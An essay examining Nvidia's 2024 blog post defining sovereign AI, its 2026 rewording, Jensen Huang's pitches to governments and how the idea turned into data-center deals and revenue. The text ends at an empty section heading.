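# Nvidia's "What Is Sovereign AI?" post and the selling of sovereign AI to governments

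## What the 2024 post says and how Nvidia later reworded it

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should be able to produce artificial intelligence itself instead of relying on foreign companies. Writers use the phrase for anything from a national language model to a data center on home soil. One influential definition comes from *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a short post by Angie Lee on the blog of Nvidia, the American chip designer. It defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The post appeared on 28 February 2024, according to *The sovereignty trap* (2024), an essay from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). In early 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was pressing the same case on governments in person, and national projects that run on Nvidia hardware followed. People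 still disagree about whether the idea is sound policy, a pitch for chips, or some of both.

### Chips, AI factories and digital sovereignty

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. It was first made to draw video-game images, which takes a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training an AI model takes much the same kind of arithmetic, and most large models now train and run on Nvidia's GPUs. The company also sells complete servers, the networking equipment that connects them, and software to run on them. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers.

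Countries that buy this equipment mostly want it for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers need GPUs both to train these models on enormous amounts of text or other data and to run them afterwards to answer users' requests (inference). Nvidia calls a data center that does both jobs an "AI factory", which Lee describes as a place "where data comes in and intelligence comes out".

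Digital sovereignty is the older and broader idea that a state should control the data, networks and software its society depends on. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes how fear of over-dependence on Chinese suppliers, and of the surveillance and strategic risks that might follow, shaped technology policy in London, Brussels and Washington. In cloud computing, the same concern led to the "sovereign cloud", a service that keeps a country's data under that country's rules. ABI Research's *Sovereign AI Has Emerged as an Extension from Cloud Sovereignty* presents Huang's proposal as the next step. That step is quite large, because a sovereign cloud mainly concerns where data is stored and whose law applies to it, whereas sovereign AI requires a country to acquire the means of producing AI, including a large number of GPUs.

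IBM's chief executive called for sovereign AI before Huang did, according to SiliconANGLE's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024). *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence* (Everill, 2024) recounts that in November 2023 Huang told Aude Durand, deputy chief executive of the French telecoms group iliad, that private companies had driven the first wave of AI adoption and that a second had begun. He attributed the second wave to the spread of AI into new industries and to governments' recognition that every country must build sovereign AI. Huang also raised the subject with investors on an earnings call that month, as Inquirer's *Sovereign AI* (2024) notes. He was therefore using the phrase with customers and shareholders about three months before Nvidia published a definition of it.

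### The post of February 2024

Lee opens by arguing that AI now belongs with the domestic infrastructure nations have long paid for in transport, communications, commerce, entertainment and healthcare. Governments were already receptive to this. CNAS's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024), the same commentary on a Washington think tank's site, describes governments that had begun to treat AI as infrastructure and not only as a problem. The comparison is weakened, though, by the fact that a road has to be in the country that uses it, while a person in Rome can use a model that runs in Virginia. Lee therefore needs a reason for AI to be domestic, and gives two. Countries want the economic gains for themselves, and models that local teams train on local datasets can include dialects, cultures and practices that other models miss. Lee's main example is speech models that help preserve indigenous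 languages.

Of the four parts of Lee's definition, infrastructure gets the most space. Lee divides it into physical infrastructure and data infrastructure, and includes "sovereign foundation models" in the latter. Lee discusses workforce mainly in terms of training programs. Lee never explains "business networks", but from the examples, the term seems to cover the telecoms companies, cloud providers and conglomerates that do the building. Lee also doesn't specify whether a nation's "own" means owned by the state, owned by a domestic company, or just located within the country. Nvidia soon published a shorter definition in another blog post, *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*. This definition is based on domestic infrastructure, local datasets and regional culture, and doesn't mention workforce or business networks.

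Lee describes two ways for governments to get the computing power. Some buy and operate AI clouds together with state-owned telecoms companies or utilities. Others sponsor a local cloud company to run a shared platform for public and private users. Nvidia's AI Nations program has worked with governments since 2019 on training and on building up local AI industries.

The rest of the post describes five national examples. The table shows which part of each is local and which part comes from Nvidia, based on Lee's descriptions.

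| Country | Local part | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|
| France | Scaleway, a cloud company in the iliad group, owns the machine | 127 DGX H100 systems, networking, AI Enterprise software |
| Italy | Fastweb, a telecoms company, contributes its own cloud and cybersecurity systems and plans a model trained from the start in Italian | A DGX supercomputer, AI Enterprise software |
| India | Tata Group is building AI infrastructure; Reliance Industries plans a model for India's languages | GH200 chips for Tata; support for university researchers and developers |
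| Japan | SoftBank, in a public-private partnership, plans a platform for 5G and 6G and a network of AI factories | Joint development, workforce training, help with Japanese language models; Lee names no chip |
| Singapore | The National Super Computer Center, and AI factories that the telecoms company Singtel is building | H100 GPUs for the center; Hopper GPUs and reference designs for Singtel |

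Much of this was still only planned in February 2024. Fastweb "will build", Reliance "will develop", and Scaleway and Tata were partway through their projects. The examples are evidence that large companies had placed orders or announced plans, but they don't show whether sovereign AI had yet benefited any country.

They also stretch the word "own" considerably. Fastweb is a subsidiary of Swisscom, and the Swiss government owns most of Swisscom. Lee mentions this in passing, but it means that another state owned most of the flagship of Italian sovereign AI.

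The French case comes with enough numbers to work through. A DGX H100 is a ready-made Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs inside, so Scaleway's 127 systems hold 127 × 8 = 1,016 GPUs. Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs and its Quantum-2 InfiniBand equipment forms the network. The AI Enterprise software is Nvidia's as well. The French side of the arrangement is the owner, and the owner is a private company: Scaleway belongs to iliad, the group whose deputy chief executive had interviewed Huang three months before. Lee reports no French government money or control, and says nothing about whose data the machine would process. That makes it hard to place on either of Lee's two routes. Scaleway is not a state telecoms company, and if the state sponsored it as a local cloud, the post has no trace of that. What France had, on this account, was a French company with a large American computer. This may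 well be worth having, since the operator answers to French law and French customers can rent time on it. It is still a good deal less than a nation producing AI with its own infrastructure. (The machine was also small by later standards. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced plans for more than 200,000 GPUs in Israel, nearly two hundred times as many.)

Lee writes that AI may generate trillions of dollars worldwide but doesn't say what 1,016 GPUs cost to buy, power or replace. Lee also doesn't say who manufactures the chips or how long a buyer might wait for them, and never mentions export licenses, the US government permission that a seller needs before shipping advanced AI chips to certain foreign buyers. Readers wouldn't expect a company blog to dwell on the drawbacks of its products, but the missing licenses bear on the definition of sovereign AI, because a foreign government that can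 refuse the next shipment has some say over how far a country's "own" infrastructure can grow.

### The July 2026 version

In July 2026 Nvidia published a text that follows Lee's almost paragraph by paragraph and never uses the word "sovereign". Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reported on it on 7 July. The comparison with older infrastructure is still there in Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, and so are the indigenous languages, the two routes to computing capacity and a quotation from Huang about AI factories as the "bedrock" of modern economies. The main changes of wording are these:

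| Passage | February 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What nations do with data | "control their own data" | "protect and use their data" |
| Core formula | "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks" | "national infrastructure, data, talent and business networks" |
| Economic promise | "trillions of dollars" | No figure |
| Heading of the case for it | "Why Sovereign AI Is Important" | "Why AI Capabilities Matter" |
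| Models | "sovereign foundation models" | "foundation models" |
| Computing capacity | "sovereign AI clouds" | "AI clouds" |
| Work of AI Nations | "sovereign AI capabilities" | "AI ecosystems and workforce" |

Lee's core formula defined the term "sovereign AI." The nearest equivalent in the later wording drops the term and describes what countries are already doing, so it gives readers no test to apply to a particular project.

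The material Nvidia added favors national control, although the changes in the table alone could suggest a retreat from it. Nvidia now lists five "ingredients" of a national strategy: a conviction that domestic AI matters for growth, security and culture; a workforce with AI skills, and basic AI literacy among everyone else; models trained and fine-tuned with local data; a local ecosystem of investors, developers and customers; and AI factories. It sets conditions on two of these that Lee never set. The models should run on local infrastructure, "subject only to local laws", and the AI factories should be "locally owned, operated and governed". Fastweb's supercomputer would be hard to count as locally owned, because Fastweb has a Swiss parent.

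Nvidia's later version replaces all five of Lee's national examples with three about services, and it mentions no supercomputers or GPU counts. In France, AI agents from ThinkDeep search documents for the economy and finance ministry. Nvidia says they cut each search from two days to two minutes and saved 2 million euros across 10,000 employees. India's Sarvam offers models and voice agents in the country's 22 official languages. In Brazil, tools from Widelabs help the public ministry of Rio Grande do Sul with investigations and court records. These examples come closer than the 2024 ones to showing a public benefit, but the figures are Nvidia's own, and it doesn't explain how it calculated them.

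All three still run on Nvidia technology. Nvidia describes Sarvam's platform as "powered by NVIDIA GPUs and built entirely on domestic infrastructure", which only makes sense if "domestic" refers to where the machines are and who runs them, not where the chips come from. Like Lee's text, the July text does not mention the price of an AI factory, the supply of chips or export licenses.

### What became of the word "sovereign"

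Nvidia made a similar edit to an older page at around the same time. In February 2024, shortly before Lee's post, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country should own the production of its intelligence. Caulfield wrote up the talk for the company blog in *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*. That headline was still in place on 23 June 2026, but by 22 August Nvidia had shortened it to "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the body with "AI adapted for each country". The phrase "sovereign AI" had appeared only in Caulfield's framing, and Huang's quoted remarks are the same in both copies.

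Nvidia gave no explanation with the retitled report or the July text and has made no known public statement about the change, so its motive is unknown. Nvidia listed Lee's post under the blog tag "Sovereign AI" on 16 February 2026, and the latest known copy dates from 10 March. It is unclear whether the post is still online or whether Nvidia meant the July text to replace it.

Nvidia did not drop the term everywhere. On 7 June 2026 it ran a post about turning Britain's "sovereign AI ambition" into action. Several older pages kept the term after the July text came out. A conference page on which Nvidia advertised "the rise of sovereign AI" was unchanged on 1 August, and a technical article about telecoms companies and their "sovereign AI factories" was still online in late August. A report on Nvidia's 2025 conference, in which the company described sovereign AI in terms close to Lee's, also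 kept the term. These older pages are weak evidence that Nvidia chose to keep it, since the company may not have got round to updating them.

Material from the autumn is better evidence. Nvidia used "sovereign" in the headline of *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), published on 21 October during its conference in Berlin. Basu (2026), in *I am giving you money!* for Axios, reported that at the same event the company announced a package of chips and open-weight models (which customers can download and run on their own machines) as a way to offer "sovereign" AI.

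By November, Nvidia was using different terms for different audiences. On its page for the US government, it had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's name for the technology, and promised to help all nations become "SI Nations". On the equivalent European page, it kept "AI Nations" and reused one of Lee's sentences about the growing imperative to invest in "sovereign AI capabilities", but dropped the word "sovereign".

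## Huang's arguments to governments and how well they hold

### The Dubai talk

Huang made the case for sovereign AI on 12 February 2024, sixteen days before Lee's post, in an on-stage interview with Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence. It was the first day of the World Governments Summit in Dubai, which more than 4,000 delegates from 150 countries attended, by NVIDIA's count. Huang had spent the previous six months meeting leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, so he had probably rehearsed much of what he said.

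Huang told the audience that a new industrial revolution had begun, and that it produced intelligence rather than energy or food. Every country therefore needed to own the production of its own intelligence. He said a country's data codifies its culture, history and even common sense, and that the country itself should refine that data into a "national intelligence". "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he added, as BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024) reported.

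Al Olama asked what Huang would do as the leader of a developing country. Huang said he would build infrastructure and first use it to encode the country's language and culture in its own large language model. World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024), the organizers' press release, adds his comparison to countries that must build generators if they want energy and farms if they want food. He said it was "not that costly" and "not that hard", and that some interests were mystifying the technology so that others would do nothing and rely on them.

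Al Olama replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision," and said that the UAE was already moving aggressively on language models and computing power. Huang praised the Emirati work on Arabic. According to Scaria, who covered the talk for the news site Zawya, he also named Saudi Aramco and Abu Dhabi's Core42 as companies already codifying the language. Huang did not address the US export rules, which Washington had tightened the previous October. In November, Nvidia had said it was working with customers in China and the Middle East to obtain licenses. Some of the governments Huang was urging to build as fast as they could therefore needed US permission to buy Nvidia's product.

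The argument comes down to four premises:

1. A nation's data and culture belong to it, and it should encode them in a model of its own.
2. AI capacity is infrastructure, like roads or electricity, so each country needs some at home.
3. Building that capacity is neither very costly nor very hard.
4. A country that waits will fall behind.

A government can accept some of these and reject others, and they support quite different purchases.

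### A model that carries the national culture

Huang's strongest argument here concerns libraries. In February 2024 he told VentureBeat that much of a country's history sits in national libraries that have digitized it but never put it online. A foreign developer who trains a model on the public internet will miss that material. The model may also reproduce one country's habits at another's expense. The same article gives the example of Chernobyl, which Ukrainians spell "Chornobyl". Huang has also made a financial argument, saying on the November 2023 earnings call that countries could not afford to export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them".

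"Your country owns the data" is a strange claim if read literally. A novel belongs to its author or publisher, a medical record concerns a patient, nobody owns a proverb, and more than twenty countries share Arabic. Huang could reply that a government only needs the right to train on this material, which a national library can often arrange. That seems fair, but it makes the premise about permissions rather than machines. Who gets to decide what counts as the national culture is a separate worry.

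VentureBeat's reporter asked Huang why sovereign AI has to exist within a country's borders if data can be secure anywhere. Huang answered that there was no reason to let somebody else scrape a country's internet and take its data. That explains why a country might want to train the model itself, but not why the computers have to be inside its borders.

Suppose a small country downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of the country's own texts. The country rents machines abroad to fine-tune the model and to run it afterward.

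| Aim | Does this arrangement meet it? |
|---|---|
| Encode the language and customs | Mostly, if the original model already has a fair grasp of the language |
| Hold a model that no foreign company can withdraw | Yes, as long as the country keeps its own copy |
| Keep sensitive data solely under domestic law | No, because the data sits on foreign machines |
| Keep services running if the landlord refuses service | Only if the country can move its copy to other machines quickly |
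| Train local experts | Partly: they learn to adapt and run models, but not to build a data center or train a model from nothing |
| Keep the economic gains | Partly: rent goes abroad, while income from local services can stay |

Huang himself has argued for this route. In September 2025 he told the investor Brad Gerstner that countries "don't have to start from the ground" because the leading models pick up a culture fairly quickly (transcript in The Singju Post). In July 2026 he defended the use of Chinese open-weight models in an Axios interview, which 林 (2026) published in Chinese as *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*. He argued that anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, add safeguards and run it in a sealed environment. The hardware can be foreign too. In the UAE, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 was operating supercomputers from the American chipmaker Cerebras that were located in the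 United States.

Renting computing capacity falls short mainly on protecting sensitive data and avoiding dependence on the provider. Both problems are fairly cheap to reduce. One server with eight GPUs can fine-tune and run many of the smaller open-weight models, so a country could handle its health and court records at home and rent capacity for everything else. The cultural premise is a decent reason for a country to have its own model and perhaps a server room, but not an AI factory.

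### AI as infrastructure

Huang's case depends more on the premise that AI is infrastructure, which he has repeated more than any other. He put AI alongside "water, roads, electricity, the internet" when he spoke to ministers from the G20 group of large economies in September 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to build AI infrastructure* (2026). He also argued on practical grounds that domestic capacity supports a country's researchers, students and start-ups. A university that rents computing power abroad has to compete for it with richer customers, and a government can do little about the price.

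Events in June 2026 supported Huang better than any of his analogies, because they made the fear of a cut-off harder to dismiss as theoretical. 方 (2026) reported from Taiwan, in *黃仁勳警告AI黑市資料中心不可行 點名美國國安優先*, that the American AI company Anthropic had switched off its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at the US government's request. Any hospital or ministry abroad that had built a service on either model would have had to replace that model because of a decision in Washington.

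But what would have protected such a customer? A domestic data center would not have been enough, because a rented American model can disappear from a machine in Lisbon as easily as from one in Virginia. The customer would have needed a model it could keep, plus somewhere to run it. A data center at home does help with the second part, and US export controls on new chips don't switch off the ones a country already has. (They do limit replacements. At Nvidia's shareholder meeting that same month, Huang said the company would put US national security ahead of any business opportunity that conflicted with it.)

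The comparison with electricity also proves less than Huang wants. Luxembourg imports most of its power and manages well, because it has reliable neighbors and a shared grid. VentureBeat lists earthquakes, terrorist attacks and government spying as reasons to have more than one data center, but a backup in a friendly country protects against the first two just as well as one at home, and perhaps better. Jon Metzler, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that smaller countries might form regional networks. Shilpa Kolhatkar, who runs Nvidia's AI Nations program, agreed that this can make sense and pointed to the Nordic countries. If so, it is more plausible that each country needs secure access to data centers than that each needs some at home, and governments that took this view would buy fewer of them.

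### Cost and difficulty

Huang argued that AI infrastructure is "not that costly" because AI machines are just "computers that you can buy". Al Olama's side brought up countries that can't afford them. Huang answered that university researchers were speeding up innovation and would bring the cost down, and he credited the industry with a million-fold improvement in computing over ten years.

India offers a check on this. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 to pay for shared computing, datasets, skills and support for start-ups, and approved more than 10,000 crore (100 billion) rupees for it, according to IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity* (2026). That was roughly $1.2 billion at the exchange rate of the time, or less than a dollar for each of India's 1.4 billion people, so Huang was right about India. Estonia has about a thousandth of India's population, and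 the same program there would cost nearly $900 per person. Estonia could buy something much smaller, but the cost of training a model doesn't fall with the number of people who speak the language.

What the money buys also matters. In the Gerstner interview, Huang put the land, power and building for a very large AI data center at $15 billion before any chips, more than twelve times the cost of India's whole program. Minutes later he called the construction of AI supercomputers "the most complex systems problem humanity has ever endeavored". That fits awkwardly with "not that hard", but it doesn't quite contradict it, because he was talking about clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, while in Dubai he was addressing countries that had yet to buy their first. Many governments could build a modest machine for researchers, but not one that could train a rival to the best American models.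 Huang's phrase in Dubai, "your own large language model", covers both cases, and he didn't say how good a model he meant.

### The price of waiting

In Dubai, Huang told governments to build "as fast as you can", and at the G20 meeting he called being left behind "the single worst outcome". Some of this urgency is reasonable. Engineers take years to train. In the July 2026 interview, Huang also described shortages of chips, memory, power and land that slow construction, and a government that orders late may face a long wait.

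Nvidia's hardware improves so fast that buying early is risky. Huang told Gerstner that Blackwell, Nvidia's 2025 generation of chips, had a 30-fold advantage over the previous generation, Hopper, in output for a given amount of power. He was using Hopper as a stand-in for a rival's weaker chip, to argue that a data center with limited power shouldn't accept such chips even for free. Scaleway's H100s and the chips that Singapore was installing are Hoppers. A country that took his advice in February 2024 could have ended up with equipment that he was using nineteen months later as an example of a bad bargain. The 30-fold figure comes from the seller, and an old H100 still does useful work, but the rapid improvement is a serious argument for buying late or renting. Huang's hope that research would make AI cheaper for poor countries also supports doing so.

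One could argue against waiting for a better chip because there will be one every year, so a country that always waits never starts. It will also have no engineers who know how to use the better chip when it arrives. This seems to me a good argument for a small early purchase, but a weak one for a large purchase.

"Left behind" is also ambiguous, because a country can be slow to use AI or slow to build its own. Huang told the G20 ministers that the worst outcome is "that you don't take advantage of it". A country takes advantage of AI when its hospitals, firms and schools use it, and they can do that with rented models on rented machines. Adopting AI slowly may well harm a country. Huang would need a further argument to show that building slowly does too, and the closest he comes is his point about the shortage of chips.

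### How the message changed in 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025 Huang repeated the argument he made in Dubai. In March he recorded a conversation with Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral. According to its summary, a16z's *Jensen Huang, Anjney Midha and Arthur Mensch on Winning the Global AI* explains why no one will build a country's AI for it. Chan reports in *Nvidia chief calls AI ‘the greatest equalizer’* that Huang spoke at London Tech Week in June, then joined Mensch and President Emmanuel Macron in Paris to present AI as a national priority, and was scheduled to visit Germany next.

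Huang was milder in his September 2025 interview with Gerstner. He recommended that every country use OpenAI, Gemini, Grok and Anthropic, and "also dedicate resources to learn how to build AI" for manufacturing, national security and other areas where it had particular needs. His best-known line on the subject, "Nobody needs atomic bombs. Everybody needs AI," was his reply when Gerstner compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb.

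That line is probably the source of a July 2026 headline, *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons* (Ho, 2026), though it is unclear whether Huang made the comparison again that month. In the original remark, he was playing down the parallel with weapons, not ranking AI above them. He then called AI "modern software" and said, "We just reinvented computing." Zuhair's *"No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI," Says NVIDIA CEO* had already turned the remark into a claim that AI infrastructure is more critical than the bomb.

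At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, the cloud data centers that house them, models, and applications. He told countries to "build your own AI" and called language and culture their "fundamental natural resource" (World Economic Forum, 2026). Quartz (2026) was unimpressed, remarking that he had "made a technology story sound like a construction story". In March, Huang (2026) predicted that "every country will build it" when he wrote up the idea in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*.

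Huang discussed which of the five layers a country needs on 2 September 2026, on stage with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He said each country should decide which layers to invest in, and "You don't have to develop all of them." He said a country should use off-the-shelf AI wherever it can and build as much as it needs, because "You can't outsource all of your intelligence to somebody else." He added that the United States would lead across all five layers and would love to partner with everybody.

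This asks for much less than owning "the production of their own intelligence". Some of the difference is clarification, since Huang never told the Emiratis to design their own chips. But a country that uses foreign models wherever it can lets other people do much of the work, which he had warned against in Dubai. He had given the milder advice a year earlier and then returned to "build your own AI" at Davos, so the change wasn't a steady retreat. The setting may partly explain the milder advice, as it would have been odd to tell ministers to avoid American AI while sitting next to the US commerce secretary.

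Huang returned to Europe in October. Basu followed him through France and Britain, where Huang announced investments in start-ups, and then to Sweden, where he unveiled a supercomputer and compared Nvidia's technology to a "time machine" for scientific research. In Germany, Huang urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz to go easier on regulation, saying, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive." Earlier, in Dubai, he had cited cars and aviation as industries that governments regulated successfully.

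By September 2026, energy, chips and models had become optional in Huang's pitch, but countries were still told to build data centers, where they would install Nvidia's equipment. If countries really could pick their layers, a small one might choose applications and rent the rest. At Chapel Hill, however, Huang said that "every single country needs to build infrastructure", and Lutnick said of other governments, "They've got to build the data centers." Locally owned AI factories were also among the five elements of a national strategy that Nvidia had published in July, as Tarre reported.

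## How the pitch became deals and revenue

### From a national goal to an order for chips

Huang makes his pitch to presidents and ministers, but ministries rarely place the orders. In most of these projects, a domestic company buys the machines, and the government sets a goal, offers some money, or helps with land and electricity. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) used public information to identify 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the establishment of AI factories as of June 2026. The count doesn't reflect computing power, so Ecuador, where the telecoms operator Telconet runs an AI factory for uses such as urban safety, counts as much as India.

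In India, the government set the goal with the IndiaAI Mission, but it doesn't buy most of the machines itself. It approves private cloud companies and subsidizes the rent that start-ups and researchers pay them. Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, a post on Nvidia's blog, lists the company's hardware partners as two cloud companies, Yotta and E2E Networks, and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T). Nvidia supplies them with GPUs, networking and software. It also offers free software, mentoring and workshops to universities that hold grants from India's national research foundation, which means many of the country's future engineers will learn on Nvidia's tools.

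Finally, customers rent the capacity. Yotta's include both companies and public bodies, and it charges them by use. Sarvam, the language-model company, trained its models on H100s belonging to Yotta and other Nvidia partners.

In other countries the buyer is more often a telecoms operator, such as Ooredoo in Qatar. Operators already have data centers and networks, and they answer to a national regulator. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how operators fit Nvidia's GPU clusters into buildings they run. Nvidia makes this easier by selling the AI factory as a complete design, so the buyer doesn't have to choose and connect chips, cables, cooling and software from different suppliers. Some of these factories can be ready in as little as 90 days.

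Selling the whole design also raises Nvidia's income from each site. The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) on 26 August. It was $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which had just begun to ship. Huang said on the same call that a gigawatt now costs about $60 billion to build. Roughly two-thirds of the price of a new AI factory would therefore go to Nvidia, and the local share would be mostly land, buildings, power and cooling.

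### Who pays if the customers don't come

A cloud company that borrows to buy GPUs takes the first loss if hospitals and start-ups don't rent them, because it must still repay its lenders. Lenders therefore usually want a long contract with a single large customer before they finance a data center. That is a problem for a national project meant to serve many small customers, who can't sign such contracts.

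To solve this, Nvidia guarantees part of the cloud company's income, as Kress described on the August call. Under this "take-or-pay" commitment, Nvidia pays for a portion of the capacity even if nobody uses it. In return, it takes a share of what the cloud company earns above the guaranteed amount. As an invented example, suppose a data center could earn $1 billion a year when fully rented, and Nvidia guarantees the first $300 million. In the simplest version, if customers pay only $200 million, Nvidia pays the remaining $100 million. If they pay $800 million, Nvidia collects a share of the $500 million above the guarantee. Kress said that under this model "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

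Kress added that outside lenders still judge each deal on its merits and that Nvidia isn't making loans. That is true, but a company that guarantees someone's income loses money when demand falls short, just as a lender does.

Outside the Gulf, governments risk mainly their subsidies and the land and power they could have given to someone else. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia's main customer, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, so the state is in effect the buyer and bears the loss if the computing capacity goes unused.

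### Six projects compared

The announcements are hard to compare because some give the number of GPUs and others give electrical power. In August, Nvidia's Kress said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. The ratio changes with each generation of chips, so it is useful only for order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Project | Buyer and owner | Announced | Public money | Latest known status |
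|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti Cloud, India | Yotta | More than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | Subsidized rent for some users | Reported as deployed in February 2026 |
| L&T, India | L&T | "Gigawatt-scale"; first sites of 30 and 40 megawatts | No sum known | Planned in February 2026 |
| Industrial AI cloud, Germany | Deutsche Telekom | 10,000 GPUs | None known, but the German state holds a large minority of the shares | Launched in late 2025 |
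| Mistral, France | Mistral | 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems | None known | Number in service unclear |
| Australia | Eight data center operators and the cloud companies they host | Up to 2 gigawatts by 2027 | None known | Operators committing land and power |
| Israel | Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI | More than 200,000 GPUs by 2030 | None known | Construction under way |

Yotta's cluster is the largest in the table reported as installed. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia backs India’s sovereign AI push with gigawatt-scale infrastructure* reported that Yotta had already deployed 20,000 GPUs. But Puri, writing for Nvidia in the same week, described Yotta as "building" infrastructure powered by that number, so some of the chips may still have been on order.

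L&T's project has the widest gap between headline and plan. The two sites on its initial roadmap total 70 megawatts, or 7% of the gigawatt in the headline. They would hold roughly 25,000 GPUs, making the project about 25 times the size of the machine Scaleway was installing when Lee wrote the 2024 post. L&T may well add more capacity later.

Australia's figure is the biggest and least certain. At 350,000 GPUs and $40 billion per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts would take about 700,000 GPUs and bring Nvidia as much as $80 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's 2-Gigawatt Australia Buildout Shows Sovereign AI Demand Is Real* (2026) presents the project as evidence that sovereign demand is turning into durable orders, but it describes only operators committing land and electricity and one company, Sharon AI, planning to deploy "up to" 68,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of what would fill the sites. The operators'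 commitments are real, since land and power are scarce, but they have yet to find buyers for most of the chips.

In Israel, Nvidia named four companies that will install the GPUs in phases. By the same rough conversion, 200,000 GPUs would need a little over half a gigawatt. Of these companies, Crusoe is American and Nebius is based in Amsterdam, so foreign companies will own a good part of what Nvidia presents as Israel's domestic capacity to create intelligence, much as with Fastweb in Italy.

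The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" is the clearest example of public money still to come. In August 2026 the European Commission was taking bids for up to seven of these very large data centers, at a total cost of €30 billion, of which about €10 billion would be public. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) explains that only about €1 billion of the public share had been committed, and that the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Nvidia's data center business takes in about €1 billion a day.

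Nvidia's campaign seems to have done more to spread the term "sovereign AI" than to cause the deals. Meinhardt and colleagues call the company a primary driver of the term, and they date the idea's worldwide spread to the period after Huang's speeches and the launch of Nvidia's sovereign AI programs in February 2024. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission eight days after Lee's post appeared, too soon for the post to have prompted a billion-dollar program. Tata, Reliance and Scaleway had already made the plans that Lee cited. Later projects also had other causes, above all rising demand for AI of every kind, which would have sold many of these chips without the sovereign AI pitch. Huang's visits probably helped determine when some governments acted and whose equipment local companies bought. The post itself can hardly have done more than give the idea a clear definition.

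### What Nvidia earns from sovereign AI

Nvidia began giving revenue figures for sovereign AI in May 2024. In that month's quarterly results, Huang named it among several "multibillion-dollar" markets, and Kress told investors that revenue from it could approach the high single-digit billions that fiscal year, up from nothing the year before. National supercomputing centers had already used Nvidia's GPUs for years, so some of the early growth probably came from relabeling the kinds of sales Nvidia was already making to governments.

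The forecasts then rose quickly. In August 2024 Kress raised the estimate for the year to the low double-digit billions of dollars. A year later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she forecast more than $20 billion for fiscal 2026, over twice the previous year's amount.

Meinhardt and colleagues repeat a reported figure of roughly $30 billion for Nvidia's sovereign AI sales, or 14% of its revenue, without naming the year. The figure is plausible and almost certainly refers to fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for that year, and $30 billion is 13.9% of that. The figure also puts sovereign sales well above the forecast made in August 2025.

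By the time the Stanford brief came out in July, the figure was out of date. Kress said in August 2026 that sovereign AI revenue had grown 35% in one quarter and had more than tripled in a year. Kress didn't give a dollar amount, but if the same quarter of fiscal 2026 brought in between a sixth and a quarter of that year's $30 billion, it brought in $5 billion to $7.5 billion. Tripling that gives a rough estimate of $15 billion to $22.5 billion for the same quarter a year later, out of total revenue of $96 billion. For the next quarter, which ended in October, NVIDIA's headline figures were company and data center totals that don't separate sovereign customers from the rest.

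It is harder to say which sales count as sovereign than how much they total. Nvidia now divides its data center revenue into hyperscale and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise), and Fortune (2026) lists sovereign AI as part of ACIE. Kress said that the sovereign business comes "primarily through the regional neoclouds". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, and Kress's regional examples included Yotta in India, Firmus in Australia, Firebird in Armenia and Cassava Technologies in Africa.

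Most sovereign revenue therefore comes from private companies that serve a country or region, sometimes with public help, rather than from governments. India's whole mission, at a little over $1 billion, would cover about a thirtieth of Nvidia's sovereign sales in fiscal 2026. A neocloud's customers don't have to be local, either. Kress said on the same call that hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. If Nvidia counts sales by who buys the chips, a GPU that a regional cloud buys and rents to Microsoft could count as sovereign AI. Nvidia hasn't explained how it treats such cases, so the $30 billion is best taken as sales to regional buyers, not as a measure of how much AI capacity governments control or use.

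### Why Nvidia wants buyers beyond the hyperscalers

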